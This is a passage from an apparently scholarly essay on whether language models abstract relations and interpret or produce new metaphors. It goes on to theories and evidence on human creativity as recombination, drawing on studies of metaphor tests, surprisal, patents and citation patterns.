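With only 200 examples, the networks learned the training problems but failed on new ones. In the bottom row, where every token always had the same role, the networks solved new problems of the same kind almost perfectly without using the variable, because they could learn which tokens went with which role. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks trained this way on a small vocabulary failed. The effects of diversity also appeared in a network with no attention heads, so they do not depend on the design of transformers. But the networks reproduced only the first of the three stages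 and applied the pattern by another method.

These results support Hinton's conclusion better than his reason for it. The networks in the first row had about 94 million parameters, so they could store about 340 million bits if each parameter holds 3.6 bits, as Morris and colleagues estimated. The 100,000 examples contain about 5.4 million bits, since each combines one of two patterns with four tokens chosen from 10,000. The networks had roughly sixty times the space they needed to memorise the examples, yet they learned the abstract variable. Varied data can therefore lead to abstraction even when space is plentiful, because simpler shortcuts stop working.

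The bottom row also supports the doubt that compression must reach abstract relations. A network that can predict well from a narrow regularity may not learn a more general one, as happened with the orbit model. Some of Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies later developed the variable when training continued long after they had solved the task, but it is unclear whether large models do the same.

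The hardest step in Hinton's argument is that models store relations common to distant subjects, including subjects that nobody has compared. The interventions described here carried relations between different words, question formats and languages, but not between subjects. The closest evidence, which pairs a house's water with air in the lungs, comes only from observing a model's activity, not from changing it. A more direct test would take a model's activity for "flow falls as obstruction rises" from a prompt about pipes and insert it while the model processes a prompt about an unfamiliar system. If the model then predicted the corresponding effect, it would be using one representation for both subjects.

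## Do models understand and produce new metaphors?

Most of the analogy problems described so far describe both situations in full. A metaphor such as "This job is a jail" only names them, and the reader has to work out which features of a jail apply to the job. A new metaphor therefore tests whether a model can carry relations from one subject to another. Writing a good one is harder, because the model also has to choose what to compare the subject to.

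### Three accounts of one metaphor

In Gentner's theory, a metaphor works like a short analogy. The reader of "This job is a jail" pairs the jail with the job, the prisoner with the employee and the guards with the managers. "The jail stops the prisoner from leaving" then becomes "the job stops the employee from leaving". The job has nothing that matches the bars and locks, so the reader may supply another reason the employee can't leave, such as needing the salary.

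The psychologists Sam Glucksberg and Boaz Keysar proposed another account in 1990, in which the reader places the target in a category that the source typifies. "Jail" names a kind of building, but it can also name the wider category of unpleasant situations that are hard to leave, because a jail is a good example of one. "This job is a jail" puts the job in that category, much as "A whale is a mammal" puts whales among the mammals, so the reader does not have to match parts of a jail with parts of the job, such as guards with managers.

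The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that individual metaphors come from lasting links between whole domains, which people use in both thought and speech. For example, English speakers often describe a lack of choice as physical confinement when they say they feel trapped in a marriage, are locked into a contract or want a way out of debt. A reader who already has this link only needs to apply it to the job. Lakoff and Johnson traced many such links to bodily experience, in this case perhaps that of being held or shut in.

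These accounts require different things of a language model. If structure mapping is right, the model has to match relations. If Glucksberg and Keysar are right, a broad sense of the word "jail" could be enough. If Lakoff and Johnson are right, the model needs a link that many ordinary phrases already express. A model could learn the broad sense or the link directly from text.

### Why old metaphors are a poor test

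Brian Bowdle and Dedre Gentner combined two of these accounts in *The Career of Metaphor* (2005). They proposed that people work out a new metaphor by comparing the source with the target. If writers keep using the same source in the same way, the word takes on the abstract meaning, and people then recall it like any other meaning. "Bottleneck" has reached this stage, since someone who complains about a bottleneck at work is probably not thinking of a bottle. In Bowdle and Gentner's experiments, people preferred new metaphors in the form "X is like Y", which invites comparison, and were more willing to accept "X is Y" when the source was familiar.

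Other psychologists argue that aptness matters more than familiarity. A metaphor is apt if the source brings out something important about the target. If these psychologists are right, people might understand a very apt new metaphor as easily as a familiar one.

The distinction between old and new metaphors matters for language models because only a new metaphor requires a model to apply what it has learned to a combination it has not seen. A model can explain the figurative sense of "bottleneck" by approximate retrieval, since that sense appears in dictionaries and many sentences.

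Most metaphors in everyday text are old. In English, as many as one word in eight is metaphorical, according to *Dissecting Incongruity* (Tong, 2026), a doctoral thesis that relies on a collection of fiction, news, academic writing and conversation. Other researchers had volunteers compare the novelty of 15,155 metaphorical words from the same collection. Only 353 of them, or 2.3%, scored high enough to count as novel, according to *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026). A model could therefore handle nearly all the metaphors in ordinary text without having to work out their meanings.

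### Serbian poems and blind judges

*Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak, 2023) reports the best-known test with new metaphors, which used GPT-4 in March 2023. The researchers wanted metaphors that were both apt and unlikely to be in GPT-4's training text. Metaphors psychologists invent for experiments are usually not very apt, so they took 55 from Serbian poems of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. They translated these into English and put them in a standard form, such as "A cemetery is a sad theatre."

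The researchers also checked for memorisation. GPT-4 replied that it could analyse 14 of the original poems, but when they removed the metaphors, it could not supply the missing lines of any of them. A web search found earlier English versions of 19 of the 55 metaphors, including "Love is radiance."

GPT-4 and 39 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, each wrote one-sentence interpretations of metaphors. The instructions called the metaphors "expressions" and never mentioned metaphor. Three other students scored the interpretations from 0 to 2 without knowing that an AI had written some of them. An interpretation earned 2 points if it applied features of the metaphor's source that described its target well.

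GPT-4 had a higher average score than any of the 39 students. Its lead was about the same whether or not the metaphor had appeared online, so memory of the English versions probably does not explain it. The statistical evidence for the lead was modest (p = 0.045), and the students took part for course credit, which may not have motivated them to do their best.

Ichien and colleagues also reversed each metaphor, turning "A man is a butterfly" into "A butterfly is a man". People answered as if they had read the original order for 50% of the reversed metaphors, and GPT-4 did so for 56%. People and GPT-4 mostly did this for the same metaphors (a correlation of 0.79). GPT-4 evidently used some of the same cues as people to decide which thing should describe the other.

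GPT-4 interpreted the cemetery as a sad stage that honours life's "final acts" and draws mourners together. This reading matches the stage to the cemetery and, by implication, the audience to the mourners, as structure mapping requires. But English speakers already describe life as a play and death as its final act, so GPT-4 may have extended this familiar link to a new sentence, as Lakoff and Johnson's account suggests. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that GPT-4 could interpret new wording, but weaker evidence that it could interpret a link nobody had made before.

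GPT-4 also interpreted eight English poems, six of them unpublished. A poet and editor, who had written three of the poems and did not know an AI was involved, graded seven interpretations "excellent" and one "good". He found them accurate but "without any flair at all", and by the end suspected that a program had written them.

The journal *Metaphor and Symbol* published the study in 2024, when GPT-4 was already a year old. GPT-4's successes are still relevant because they set a lower limit on what language models can do.

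### Choosing between two paraphrases

Larger tests usually ask the solver to choose an interpretation rather than write one. Fig-QA, a public set of about 10,000 figurative sentences, gives two paraphrases with opposite meanings for each. For "This job is a hammer to the knees", the solver must decide whether the job is "easy and nice" or "brutal and difficult". Ichien and colleagues report that on 1,146 of these sentences, people were right 94.4% of the time, GPT-4 91.3% and GPT-3 68.4%.

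Owers, Simpson and Lewis (2026), in *As Easy as Rocket Science*, tested newer models on the same sentences. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 405B did not differ significantly from people. They then compared similes that strengthen an adjective, such as "as gentle as a puppy", with similes that reverse it, such as "as gentle as a shark". When asked to choose a paraphrase, every model except Llama-3.1 405B did significantly worse on the similes that reverse the adjective. People did about equally well on both kinds, scoring 93.4% on the similes that reverse the adjective and 94.0% on those that strengthen it.

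Owers and colleagues also rewrote 256 of the sentences without figurative language, so the shark sentence would become something like "She is vicious." The models handled negation well in these plain versions but struggled when it was combined with a simile. Matching words would produce this kind of mistake, because "gentle" appears in both the simile and the wrong paraphrase.

Word matching cannot be the whole explanation, because another method gave the opposite pattern. The researchers measured which paraphrase a model assigned a higher probability after the simile and a phrase such as "In other words". Here the Llama models did better on the similes that reverse the adjective, though their overall accuracy was much lower, at about 74% for Llama-3.1 405B. This method is closer to ordinary reading, where people aren't given two interpretations to choose from.

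Models may also score well on Fig-QA just by judging whether a comparison is good or bad. The two paraphrases are opposites, so knowing that a hammer to the knees is bad is often enough to choose the right one. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 may also have memorized answers, since Fig-QA appeared in June 2022, before developers trained those models but after GPT-4's training data ended.

*Language Models and the Magic of Metaphor* (Mazzoli, Suozzi and Lebani, 2025) used wrong answers that were harder to rule out, in a test of 140 metaphors from debates in the Italian parliament. For "dry numbers", one wrong answer was that the numbers lack moisture. For "bureaucratic elephant", one was something with a long trunk. A model that relied on the usual associations of "dry" or "elephant" would prefer these answers. The six models tested, all with fewer than 8 billion parameters, only partly matched human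 interpretations, and their results depended on how conventional the metaphor was.

### Fixed associations and aptness

A model might interpret metaphors by learning which literal words usually replace particular figurative ones. It could learn that "devoured" means "read eagerly" when the sentence mentions a book, without comparing reading with eating. In *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for such fixed associations by asking models to replace metaphorical words with literal ones, and vice versa, in different contexts. Some pairings stayed the same whatever the context.

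Fixed pairings help a model with conventional metaphors, whose meaning is stable, but can mislead it when a new metaphor depends on context. *Unveiling LLMs' Metaphorical Understanding* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint from the same group, cites other research in which models classified "the arms race" as a case of describing competition as war, apparently because "arms" and "war" so often occur together.

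Both versions of the work also report that models' interpretations drift away from the intended meaning. The preprint classes 15% to 25% of interpretations as irrelevant, while the 2026 abstract says only that they "can exhibit semantic drift". To measure drift, the researchers converted each interpretation into a vector and calculated its distance from a plane defined by three reference sentences, two written by people and one by the model itself. An accurate interpretation in unusual words could also lie far from the plane, so human readers would not necessarily reject the same share.

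In *LLMs replicate metaphor norms based on word co-occurrence*, Pissani, Jobanputra and Demberg (2026) had eight models rate 300 two-word metaphors, such as "sharp mind", and compared the results with ratings from 164 people. Rating familiarity requires knowing how common the phrase is, while rating aptness requires judging whether "sharp" captures something important about a mind. The table shows results for metaphors presented in sentences, except in the last two rows, which show ratings of the expression itself.

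| What raters judged | Consistency of human ratings | Correlation between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 0.88 | 0.58 to 0.77 |
| Aptness | 0.78 | 0.24 to 0.46 |
| How metaphorical the phrase is | 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| How far the senses can perceive its meaning | 0.87 | 0.44 to 0.60 |

The models agreed with people least about aptness, the rating that depends most on the relation between source and target. People were also less consistent about aptness, but not by enough to explain the models' lower agreement. Pissani and colleagues conclude that models do well when word co-occurrence is enough but have trouble with mappings between source and target.

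That conclusion is complicated by another result from the study: aptness ratings correlated more strongly with familiarity ratings in people (0.75) than in any of the models (0.52 to 0.69). If human raters also let familiarity influence their judgment of aptness, their ratings are not a pure measure of the mapping. Also, most of the metaphors were everyday phrases such as "cold feet". The study therefore shows that people and models judge metaphors differently, but it is not a strong test of whether models can work out new ones.

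Similar ratings can also hide differences between models and people. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had 211 students and several models rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or sentimental. GPT-4's average ratings for each type of sentence matched people's fairly well. The researchers then calculated how far apart the ratings were for every pair of sentences and compared the patterns of distances. The models' patterns matched people's less closely than two groups of people matched each other, particularly for idioms and slang.

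The researchers call these patterns representations, but the patterns come from the models' answers, not their internal activity. The sentences also included idioms, sarcasm and slang, but there was no category for new metaphors. An idiom such as "bite the bullet" has a fixed meaning that people learn, so these results provide little evidence about generalisation.

None of these interpretation studies tested the best models of late 2026. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, and the eight models in Pissani and colleagues' study are open models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.4 no longer has most of GPT-4's difficulties with letter-string problems, and newer models may likewise no longer fail in the same ways at interpreting metaphors.

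### What surprisal measures

Researchers have also looked for signs of novelty in the probabilities that models assign to words. The surprisal of a word is minus the logarithm of its probability, given the words before it:

surprisal(w) = −ln p(w | preceding words)

Training reduces surprisal, which is calculated here with natural logarithms instead of base 2. A word with a probability of 1 in 10 has a surprisal of 2.3, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprisal of 6.9. If new metaphors are unexpected, they should have high surprisal.

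Momen and colleagues calculated the surprisal of the 15,155 metaphorical words and compared it with the novelty scores. For the ten models without instruction training, the correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.42, so surprisal accounted for only about 10% to 18% of the variation in judged novelty.

One reason is that surprisal doesn't take later words into account. In "The arrested water shone and danced", from A. S. Byatt's novel *Still Life*, "arrested" is a metaphor because it describes water, but the model calculates its surprisal before reaching "water". The researchers therefore also tried showing the model the whole sentence with a gap, followed by the complete sentence. This raised the correlations by a few points.

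A larger problem is that a word can be improbable just because it is rare. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, found that word frequency alone predicted novelty ratings better than surprisal did, with a correlation of 0.66. They also tracked a small model through training and found that its surprisal matched the ratings best after 128 steps (a correlation of 0.62), when it had seen less than a thousandth of its training text. At that stage, its surprisal was almost entirely a measure of word frequency (a correlation of 0.95). With further training, the model learned to use context, and the correlation between its surprisal and the novelty ratings fell to 0.45.

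People judge rare words to be more novel, and models assign them low probabilities, so the moderate correlation is poor evidence that models recognise new metaphors. Surprisal also doesn't measure whether a metaphor is apt. Momen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which BERT, an older language model, gave new metaphors lower probabilities than conventional ones, but the new metaphors were hard to tell apart from nonsense.

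### Does understanding a metaphor require a body?

A model could learn links such as the one between confinement and lack of choice from its training text, because people with bodies wrote that text and their phrases reflect those links. So even if the links come from bodily experience, a system without a body might still be able to use them properly.

Colour offers a way to separate the effects of experience from those of language. Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* describes a study led by Lisa Aziz-Zadeh of the University of Southern California. Adults with ordinary colour vision, colour-blind adults, painters and ChatGPT assigned colours to abstract words such as "physics" and explained colour metaphors, some familiar ("on red alert") and others new ("a very pink party").

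Colour-blind and colour-seeing people made very similar associations, contrary to what the researchers had expected. ChatGPT's associations were consistent from one answer to the next but differed considerably from those of both groups. ChatGPT explained the pink party well by connecting pink with happiness, love and kindness. It failed more often with less familiar uses, such as "the meeting made him burgundy", and when asked for the opposite of a colour association. Painters were the most likely to use physical experience of colour to explain new metaphors.

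The similarity between colour-blind and colour-seeing people suggests that people don't need full colour vision to understand colour metaphors. It does not show that language alone is enough, because colour-blind people still see, and most see some colours. The painters' results suggest that experience helps with new metaphors. But painters also talk and read about colour more than most people, so their advantage may come partly from language.

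ChatGPT's failures fit the view that models need sensory experience. They could also reflect the general weaknesses of an older model, since many phrases in text resemble "a pink party" but almost none resemble "a burgundy meeting".

Evidence from other metaphors is mixed. *LMs stand their Ground* (Wicke, 2023) found that larger language models interpreted metaphors better when they described a more bodily action, even after allowing for features such as word length and concreteness. The opposite would be more likely if a lack of bodily experience were the main obstacle. But *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) cites earlier findings that models represent the embodied aspects of language poorly, including when they interpret metaphors. In Pissani and colleagues' study, however, most models agreed with people more about what the senses can perceive than about aptness.

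Bodily experience therefore does not appear to be generally necessary for interpreting metaphors. GPT-4 outscored students at interpreting lines of poetry about waterfalls and radiance, though it had seen neither. Experience may still help people understand some new sensory metaphors, and perhaps convey how a metaphor feels. The critic who praised GPT-4's accuracy also found it weak at describing how a poem feels to a reader, but this is one reader's judgment of a 2023 model.

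### Translating metaphors

Translating figurative language requires both interpretation and production. The translator has to recognise that an expression is figurative and find one that works in another language, which may not conventionally link the same ideas. For example, a word-for-word translation of "bite the bullet" would confuse many readers.

Dorst, Nas and Zeven (2026), in *Metaphors in Literary Post-Editing*, studied how editors revised literary translations made by language models and conventional translation systems. The editors changed about one in three metaphors. They noticed overly literal translations mostly in expressions of several words, and sometimes found it hard to decide whether a translation was acceptable. They judged the overall quality quite poor and said editing took more effort than translating from scratch.

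The figure of one in three is not an error rate, because an editor may change an acceptable metaphor as a matter of taste or overlook a weak one. It also combines conventional systems with language models, so it does not show how often language models alone went wrong.

*Extending CREAMT* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Professional literary translators were significantly faster when editing drafts from language models than when translating from scratch, and the translations were similarly creative. The study judged the creativity of whole translations, so a draft could save time even if many of its metaphors needed changes.

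### Metaphors written by people and by models

Interpreting a new metaphor is easier than producing one, because the writer has already found the comparison. Ichien and colleagues warned against treating success at one as evidence of ability at the other. In 2023, they believed that models could only vary metaphors people had already made. The critic in their study also compared two GPT-4 poems with human poems on the same themes, and described one of the GPT-4 poems as "happy rhyming akin to Sunday school joy".

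In *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity*, Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025) found the opposite ranking with a larger group. They gave 24 people and 24 models eight tasks in making new words and using language metaphorically. The models scored higher for originality, elaboration and flexibility, and did better on six of the eight tasks. But software assigned the scores, so the result does not show that readers would prefer the models' metaphors. The researchers also examined the answers themselves and found that people were more inclined to extend the rules of the language, while models more often worked within them.

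Dong and Yakura (2026) used human raters in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. They asked 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers, to describe a boring class, a disgusting food or drink, a terrible film or programme, and a messy room. Each answer had the form "It feels like … This is because …".

Some writers worked alone. Before writing, others received five complete suggestions from GPT-4o, which they could use, change or ignore. A third group invented their own metaphors, and GPT-4o suggested only the explanations. Another 351 people then rated the results from 0 to 100 without knowing that AI had been involved. The table shows the average change compared with writers who worked alone.

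| Writers and help from GPT-4o | Novelty and surprise | Fit and quality of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers, metaphors and explanations | +4.8 | +3.1 |
| Native speakers, explanations only | +2.9 | +3.2 |
| Non-native speakers, metaphors and explanations | No clear change | +3.7 |
| Non-native speakers, explanations only | No clear change | No clear change |

Readers rated the metaphors somewhat higher with GPT-4o's suggestions, but part of the 4.8-point gain may have come from better-written explanations rather than better metaphors. Native speakers' novelty scores also rose when they wrote the metaphors themselves and GPT-4o supplied only the explanations. Raters saw each metaphor with its explanation, so a well-written explanation probably made the metaphor itself seem more original.

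GPT-4o's suggestions helped weaker metaphors most. Among native speakers, novelty scores rose by 7.5 points near the bottom of the range and 4.5 near the top. Among non-native speakers, they rose only near the bottom. GPT-4o could thus help many people write a better metaphor than they would have alone.

This experiment compared people who had help with people who did not. The raters never judged metaphors written entirely by a model, so the ratings cannot show whether models or people write better ones.

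Dong and Yakura had three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, write metaphors on their own, but they measured only how varied the results were. They gave each model descriptions of the real writers, including age, education and native language, and asked it to answer as each of them. They then converted the metaphors into vectors and measured how similar each one was to the average of the others on the same topic. Higher numbers mean less variety. Native speakers working alone scored 0.42 and non-native speakers 0.40. With GPT-4o's ideas, the scores rose to 0.46 and 0.45. The most varied set from a model at normal settings scored 0.53, even though, where non-native speakers had written in their own languages, the model did the same and then translated the results.

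Models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they choose less probable words. Raising it made the metaphors more varied, but only up to a point. At the highest setting, about one word in seven from one model, GPT-4o mini, was gibberish. As with surprisal, making the words less probable did not make the metaphors apt.

The comparison may have favoured people because the tasks asked for personal memories, such as the most disgusting thing the writer had ever eaten. Hundreds of people could each recall a different meal, whereas the models had only a description of each writer's background. Some of the models' lack of variety may therefore be due to a lack of memories rather than an inability to find new sources.

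Blind ratings also cannot show whether a model has gone beyond the metaphors in its training text, because raters know only whether a comparison seems new to them. Jorge Luis Borges, whom Ichien and colleagues quote, observed that beautiful new metaphors often vary old patterns, such as comparing eyes to stars or time to a river, but he hoped that people might still invent some that belong to no accepted pattern. That is a higher standard, and much of what human poets write would also count as variation under it.

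## How far does human creativity rest on recombination?

Poets often vary old comparisons, and many psychologists think all creative people do something similar, making new things by recombination, which means joining or rearranging what they already have. The parts may be words, as when a poet calls a cemetery a "sad theatre". They may be ideas, as when a scientist explains sound as a wave, or methods, as when an engineer builds a machine from existing devices.

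The claim that creativity is recombination becomes trivial if the parts are small enough. Every English novel rearranges the same 26 letters, but this doesn't explain how anyone wrote one. A useful theory has to identify the parts people start with and explain how they pick out the few good combinations, since most are useless.

### What people combine and how they choose

In 1962 the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick proposed that creative thinking combines associated ideas, and that more remote associations produce more creative results. Most people who hear "table" think of "chair" and soon run out of other words, but according to Mednick, creative people go on to unusual ones such as "elbow". His Remote Associates Test gives three words and asks for a fourth that links them. In an example from Beaty (2014), the words are "rat", "blue" and "cottage", and the answer is "cheese". Solvers can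 use the required link to reject wrong answers such as "mouse", which goes with "rat" but not with "blue". The right answer already exists in familiar phrases, though, so the test measures how well people find remote links, not whether they can make new ones.

In *The Act of Creation* (1964), the writer Arthur Koestler described creativity as the joining of whole frames of thought, each with its own habits and rules. He argued that people usually think within one frame at a time, and that a creative act connects two normally unrelated frames, which he called bisociation. In one of his examples, Johannes Gutenberg came up with the printing press by connecting the stamping of seals with the pressing of grapes. Koestler thought that much of the search happens outside awareness, and he said less about how people tell a good connection from a bad one. The philosopher Margaret Boden considered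 this a serious gap. In a passage quoted in The Marginalian's *Decoding the Mystery of Intuition*, she objects that combining ideas "is not like shaking marbles in a bag", because people look for an intelligible link and judge whether it is interesting.

Selection is central to the theory that the psychologist Donald Campbell published in 1960. It holds that people produce ideas, test them by experiment or in their imagination, and keep the ones that succeed, much as evolution preserves useful variations. Campbell called the variation "blind" because nobody can tell in advance which idea will succeed, though some ideas may be more likely to occur to people than others.

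Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, applies Campbell's theory to combinations of ideas and actions, and gives a formula for how creative a solution is:

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is the probability that the combination comes to mind at the start, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the person already knew about its usefulness. All three run from 0 to 1. If a scientist has a fairly unlikely idea (p = 0.2) that works well (u = 0.8) and had a hunch it would (v = 0.5), then c is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.32. A routine solution to a familiar equation scores close to zero because the solver thinks of it at once and knows it will work. A perpetual motion machine scores zero because it can't work, however ingenious it is.

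The formula helps define a creative idea, but it does not support the claim that creative ideas are combinations. It does not require an idea to have parts, so a concept unlike any earlier one could score as highly as a combination.

Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner, who study language and thought, described how a combination can contain something that none of its parts had. A main example in their book *The Way We Think* (2002) is a riddle that Koestler had also used. A monk sets off up a mountain path at dawn and reaches the top at sunset. Some days later he walks back down it, also from dawn to sunset. Is there a place on the path that he reaches at the same time of day on both journeys?

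The answer becomes obvious if you imagine both journeys taking place on the same day. One monk walks up while another walks down, so they must meet, and the place where they meet is the answer. Fauconnier and Turner call this imagined day a blend. It combines two situations, each with a monk, a path and a time, and adds a meeting that neither journey included. People develop a blend by filling it in from general knowledge and imagining what happens next. They keep it if it forms a single coherent scene and they can still apply the result to the original situations.

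Boden argued that combination is only one kind of creativity. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, names three:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.
- Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. A composer who writes a new fugue under the usual rules is exploring.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, so that people can have ideas that were previously impossible within it.

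One of Boden's examples of transformation is August Kekulé's work on benzene. Chemists had pictured carbon compounds as open strings of atoms. Kekulé allowed the string to close into a ring, which opened up a class of possible molecules. In exploration, people can judge a new idea by the standards of the existing style. Transformation is harder to judge because a changed style may require changed standards, and even fellow experts may not see the value of the result at first.

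Simonton replies that exploration and transformation still combine representations, citing Einstein's special theory of relativity as an example. The same reply works for Kekulé, who knew about strings of atoms and knew what a ring was. But Boden can accept this and still say that something important changed, because a chemist could not have arrived at benzene by rearranging open strings. Kekulé recombined old parts if the parts include everything he knew, but he changed the rules if they include only the ideas that chemistry then allowed.

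Simonton also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who examined 100 major discoveries and 100 inventions and could break every one down into a combination. This result would be strong evidence for recombination only if some discoveries could have failed the test. But anyone who explains a discovery has to use concepts that readers already have, so the explanation will look like a combination of those concepts whatever the discoverer did.

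### Animals from another planet

In experiments published in 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward asked college students to imagine and draw animals on a distant planet. Even when he told them to use their wildest imagination, their animals mostly had eyes, legs and matching left and right sides.

Ward's group later gave the task to 71 students and told them that the planet was very different from Earth. Of the animals they drew, 99% had at least one familiar sense organ, 97% had at least one familiar appendage, such as a leg or wing, and 91% were symmetrical. In written comments afterwards, 63% of the students named a particular earthly animal that had influenced them. Judges rated these students' drawings less original than the other students' (3.2 compared with 4.3 on a seven-point scale).

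The researchers could also predict which animals the students would use by asking 30 other students to list the first 20 animals that came to mind. The sooner and more often an animal appeared on those lists, the more often the first group had based a creature on it (a correlation of 0.53). Humans were the main exception. Only one of the 30 students listed them, but 12 of the 71 in the first group based their creature on a human.

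Another experiment made familiar examples harder to use. Students had to invent a tool for intelligent aliens, and about half of them learned that the aliens had no arms, legs or other appendages. Most students who learned this still started with earthly tools (72%, compared with 64% of the other group), but they adapted them. Only 23% included a handle, compared with 73% of the other group, and 39% added a mouthpiece, which almost nobody in the other group did.

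People may keep familiar features because the instructions encourage it. *Task Demands and Generative Thinking* describes a follow-up in which some students had to make their creatures as different as possible from earthly animals. They varied the number of eyes and limbs more, but were just as likely as other students to include the standard features. Students who were asked for living things, with no mention of animals, departed from those features more often, yet 75% of them still used standard features. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* makes a related objection to such experiments, that the materials themselves bring familiar examples to mind. The word "animal" is a strong hint. Giving an alien eyes is also sensible, since any creature that moves around would benefit from sensing what is in front of it.

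Ward's results are good evidence that people start from concepts they already have. They are weaker evidence of recombination, because a student who gives a dog six legs has modified one concept rather than joined two. Hybrids such as the centaur are a clearer case of recombination. In *How to Build a Hybrid*, Shen and Gil (2023) point out that hybrids do not come from any single familiar creature. They argue that people still build them according to five abstract schemas, which involve properties such as parts, symmetry and orientation. On this account, people combine parts, but their general knowledge of how bodies fit together limits the result.

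The drawings cannot show the limits of human imagination, because the students did a short exercise that did not require a useful answer. A scientist who works on a problem for ten years may get much further from the starting point.

### Unusual pairs of journals

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, studied recombination in scientific work by analysing 17.9 million papers from all fields. They treated each paper's reference list as a record of the knowledge its authors had combined. If a paper cited one article from a chemistry journal and another from a biology journal, those two journals counted as a pair.

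To find out which pairs were unusual, they shuffled the citations among papers many times, while keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same. They then compared how often each pair really occurred with how often it occurred in the shuffled data:

z = (actual count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

A negative z means that scientists cite the two journals together less often than they would by chance. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

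The researchers gave each paper two scores. The median z of all its pairs shows how conventional the paper is overall, and the z at the 10th percentile shows whether it also contains some unusual pairs. A paper counted as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited after eight years. The table gives the results for papers from 1990 to 2000.

| Pairs overall | Most unusual pairs | Share of papers that became hits |
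|---|---|---|
| More conventional than in most papers | Rarer than chance | 9.11% |
| More conventional than in most papers | Not rarer than chance | 5.82% |
| Less conventional than in most papers | Rarer than chance | 5.33% |
| Less conventional than in most papers | Not rarer than chance | 2.05% |

The most successful papers added a few unusual pairs to a very conventional base. This counts against a simple reading of Mednick, on which more remote combinations are always better. Unusual pairs appeared in 49.7% of papers with three or more authors, compared with about 36% of single-author papers. Some of the most useful combining may therefore happen between people, while theories such as Simonton's focus on a single mind.

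The measure can detect that a paper cites literatures that rarely appear together, but not whether the paper combines any of their ideas, because scientists also cite work out of courtesy or to show that they know the field. Citation counts also do not measure originality directly. A paper may be cited often because it is useful, fashionable or the work of a large team with many contacts.

A paper's references can also fail to show which ideas mattered most to it. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Isaac Newton presented his theory of gravitation in accepted geometry, although his new calculus had been important in developing the theory. A reader who knew only Newton's sources would have thought the work conventional. Every paper with at least two references contains a pair of references, so the study could not have found a paper that combined nothing. It compares kinds of combination and rests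 on the assumption that science proceeds by combining.

### Patents and their codes

Patents let us count the parts more directly, because the United States patent office classifies what is new in each invention with technology codes. The code 505/160, for example, stands for using superconductors above 30 kelvin in measuring or testing devices. Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a combinatorial process*, studied the codes on patents from 1790 to 2010.

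Youn and colleagues found that 77% of patents had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, but that share later fell to about 12%. Across almost the whole period, about 60% of new patents had a set of codes that no earlier patent had, and the rest reused an existing set. But new codes became much rarer after about 1870, while the number of patents kept rising. They conclude that existing technologies, in new and old combinations, account for almost all modern invention.

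The 60% figure needs careful interpretation because the study counts a single code as a set, so a patent with one entirely new code also adds to the total of new "combinations". A new set of codes may also join technologies that were already closely related. The patent for recombinant DNA, a breakthrough, has 24 codes, but 20 are in the same broad class. In recent years, about half of the patents with several codes have had all of them in one class.

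A larger difficulty is that examiners can use only the codes that exist. If an invention introduces a concept that has no code yet, they may describe it with a combination of old codes, and the new concept will not appear in the data. The patent office partly corrects this by adding each new code to all earlier patents that used the technology. But a code's first appearance in the record is then the oldest patent that fits it, so a concept that engineers recognised only in the twentieth century may seem to date from the nineteenth. This could explain some of the apparent slowdown after 1870.

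The codes are therefore good evidence that inventors reuse a limited stock of technologies, at least at the level of detail that the patent office records. The codes cannot show how anyone thought of an invention or whether it was any good, and Youn and colleagues say that their research does not address quality.

### Can people acquire new parts?

If people only recombine concepts, their basic concepts must come from somewhere else. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), the developmental psychologist Susan Carey argues in detail that children acquire new primitives, concepts that are not just rearrangements of ones they already had. Her main example is the whole numbers.

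According to Carey, infants can keep track of up to three or four separate objects and estimate larger amounts, but neither ability lets them think of exactly seven. Two-year-olds learn to recite "one, two, three, four" much as they learn a nursery rhyme. A child at this stage may hand over one toy when asked for one, but grab a handful when asked for two or three. Over many months the child learns what "two" means, then "three". After that, usually between the ages of three and four, the child works out that each word in the list means one more than the word before, and can count out any number that the list reaches.

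Carey argues that the memorised list serves as a placeholder. At first the words have an order but almost no meaning. When the child connects the next word in the list with one more object in the set, the list acquires a meaning that neither of the infant's abilities could have expressed. She calls this process bootstrapping.

In reply, defenders of recombination can make a strong case that what looks like an entirely new concept could be a combination of simpler steps. In 2012 the cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman published a computer model that learned number words by combining simple operations, such as checking whether a set had one member, taking members away and moving to the next word in a list. The model learned the first few numbers one at a time, as children do, and then found a rule that worked for the whole list.

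However, the researchers gave the model those steps, including the ability to apply a rule repeatedly to its own result, which the counting rule needs. The model shows that recombination could produce the number concept if children start with the right parts. Carey and her critics disagree about whether children start with those parts.

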